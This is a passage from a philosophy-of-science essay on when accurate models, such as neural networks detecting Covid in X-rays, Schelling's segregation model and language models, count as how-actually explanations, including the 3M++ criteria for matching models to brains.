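Predictive accuracy helps to link a model to the world. It gives people a reason to believe the model's predictions, which may be all that a forecaster wants. A proposed explanation also has to be at least roughly accurate, since a model that failed to produce segregation could not explain it. Accuracy supports a claim about causes to the extent that a model without those causes would have predicted worse. Beisbart accepts that success across an extremely wide range of cases would suggest that a network had captured laws or causes, but he thinks that the range of present networks is too narrow.

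Oh and Jin argue that a good explanation of an accurate network is not necessarily a good explanation of the world. Accuracy means that the network's outputs match the world's outcomes, and a faithful explanation describes what the network does. Neither shows that the network reaches its answers in the way that the world produces its outcomes.

One of their examples is a 2021 study by Alex DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. They relied partly on the edges of the image and on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. These details correlated with the diagnosis because the positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that the networks used the markers by swapping them between images, which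 changed the outputs much more than swapping random patches did.

In that case more data revealed the problem. Oh and Jin then suppose that sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can test. A network that uses the patient's position and a network that uses the lungs would give the same answer for every patient and get the same score. Testing more such hospitals would not help researchers tell the two networks apart. They would need a sick patient who was positioned like a healthy one. They could edit an image to create one, or find a ward that X-rays everybody in the same position, but they would have to know something about X-rays and disease to think of either.

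Finally, Oh and Jin imagine two networks that give the correct output for every possible input but compute it differently, like the two absolute-value networks. Suppose one of them happens to work as the disease does. A scientist who had this network and a faithful explanation of it would hold a true belief about the disease, but only by luck. With the other network, she would have had equally good scores and an equally faithful explanation, but her belief would have been false.

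This argument shows that accuracy and a faithful explanation cannot establish a how-actually explanation by themselves. They can still make one more probable, but how much depends greatly on the choice of test cases. A single correct prediction about the sick patient in the healthy position would be better evidence than thousands about ordinary patients. Similarly, a researcher could use Schelling's model to predict what will happen in a city that stops its landlords from discriminating. If discrimination was the only cause of segregation, the groups should gradually mix, but if preferences are enough to keep them apart, they may not. A correct prediction about that city would be better evidence than a match with a hundred existing maps. Oh and Jin would rightly add that a researcher has to know about landlords to think of this test.

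### Language models and human language

Linguists have a similar disagreement about language models. Suzuki and Sugawara describe one camp that considers the models irrelevant to human language, another that thinks they can replace traditional theories, and a third that treats them as useful tools. Suzuki and Sugawara think the first two camps make the same mistake of judging the models' explanatory value as all or nothing.

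Some linguists argue that children could not learn grammar from what they hear without inborn knowledge specific to language. Because this is a claim about what is impossible, a language model can provide evidence against it, as Schelling's coin model did against beliefs about segregation. If a model without such knowledge learns grammar from a comparable amount of language, the inborn knowledge is not strictly necessary.

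Children learn their language from fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, while language models typically train on thousands of times as many. To make the comparison fairer, a competition called the BabyLM Challenge limits entrants to 100 million words. Some entries did about as well on tests of grammar as models trained on vastly more text, but many of the best went through their text hundreds or thousands of times, which no child does. One research group found that language models often learn patterns that occur in no human language more easily than natural ones, but another researcher found that models could judge sentences in ways that reflect grammatical structure. Even a clear success would show only that language can be learned without inborn grammar, and children might still learn it differently.

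What would it take to show that a model learns or processes language as people do? The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed that a model explains a mechanism only if its variables, and the dependencies between them, correspond to parts and activities of that mechanism. This is called the 3M constraint, short for "model-to-mechanism mapping". It seems to demand a fairly direct match between the parts of the model and the parts of the brain, so Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins suggested a version that leaves more room for abstraction, called 3M++. Suzuki and Sugawara report its two conditions:

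- **Predictively adequate runnable abstraction.** The model takes the same kind of input as the person or animal, performs the relevant task and predicts how the person or animal behaves.
- **Transform similarity.** Researchers match the model to a brain with the same kind of mathematical transformation that they use to match one individual's brain to another's.

The second condition is needed because two brains do not match neuron for neuron. If a weighted sum of several cells' activity in one monkey predicts the activity of a cell in another, for example, researchers may use weighted sums to match a network's units to a monkey's cells, but nothing more flexible. A flexible enough formula could make almost any two systems appear to match.

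Cao and Yamins think that a type of layered network for recognising objects meets both conditions as a model of primate vision. It takes natural images as input, and its mistakes resemble those of people and monkeys. Its early layers best predict activity in the first visual area of the cortex. Its middle layers correspond to an intermediate area, and its later layers to the inferotemporal cortex, which is involved in a late stage of recognising objects.

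Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that language models do not yet meet these conditions. The models predict some human behaviour, but not enough to meet the first condition. People slow down at unexpected words, so researchers use the probability that a model assigns to each word to predict reading times. The predicted times are consistently too short for sentences that mislead the reader, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", where "raced" turns out to mean "that was raced".

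The evidence on the second condition is harder to interpret. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that the internal values of some language models predicted much of the brain's response to sentences. But when Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed some of the data, they found that simple features such as sentence length and word position could account for much of that success. Neuroscientists also disagree about where the brain's main language areas begin and end, so, unlike for vision, they have no agreed series of stages to compare with a model's layers.

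Suzuki and Sugawara place language models on a continuum from how-possibly to how-actually explanations. A BabyLM model is closer to the how-actually end than an ordinary language model because its training is more like a child's. The continuum is useful for comparing research projects, but it can mislead, because children either learn grammar in roughly the way a given model does or they don't. A model's position on the continuum mainly reflects how many similarities researchers have found between it and children.

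Neither condition of 3M++ requires anyone to understand the model. A network could predict people's mistakes, match their brains layer by layer and still be opaque, in which case it would fail de Regt's requirement of intelligibility. Neuroscientists would have good evidence that the network recognises a chair in much the way a brain does, but they would still have to work out how. They could at least do some of that work on the network, where they can record every unit and undo every change.
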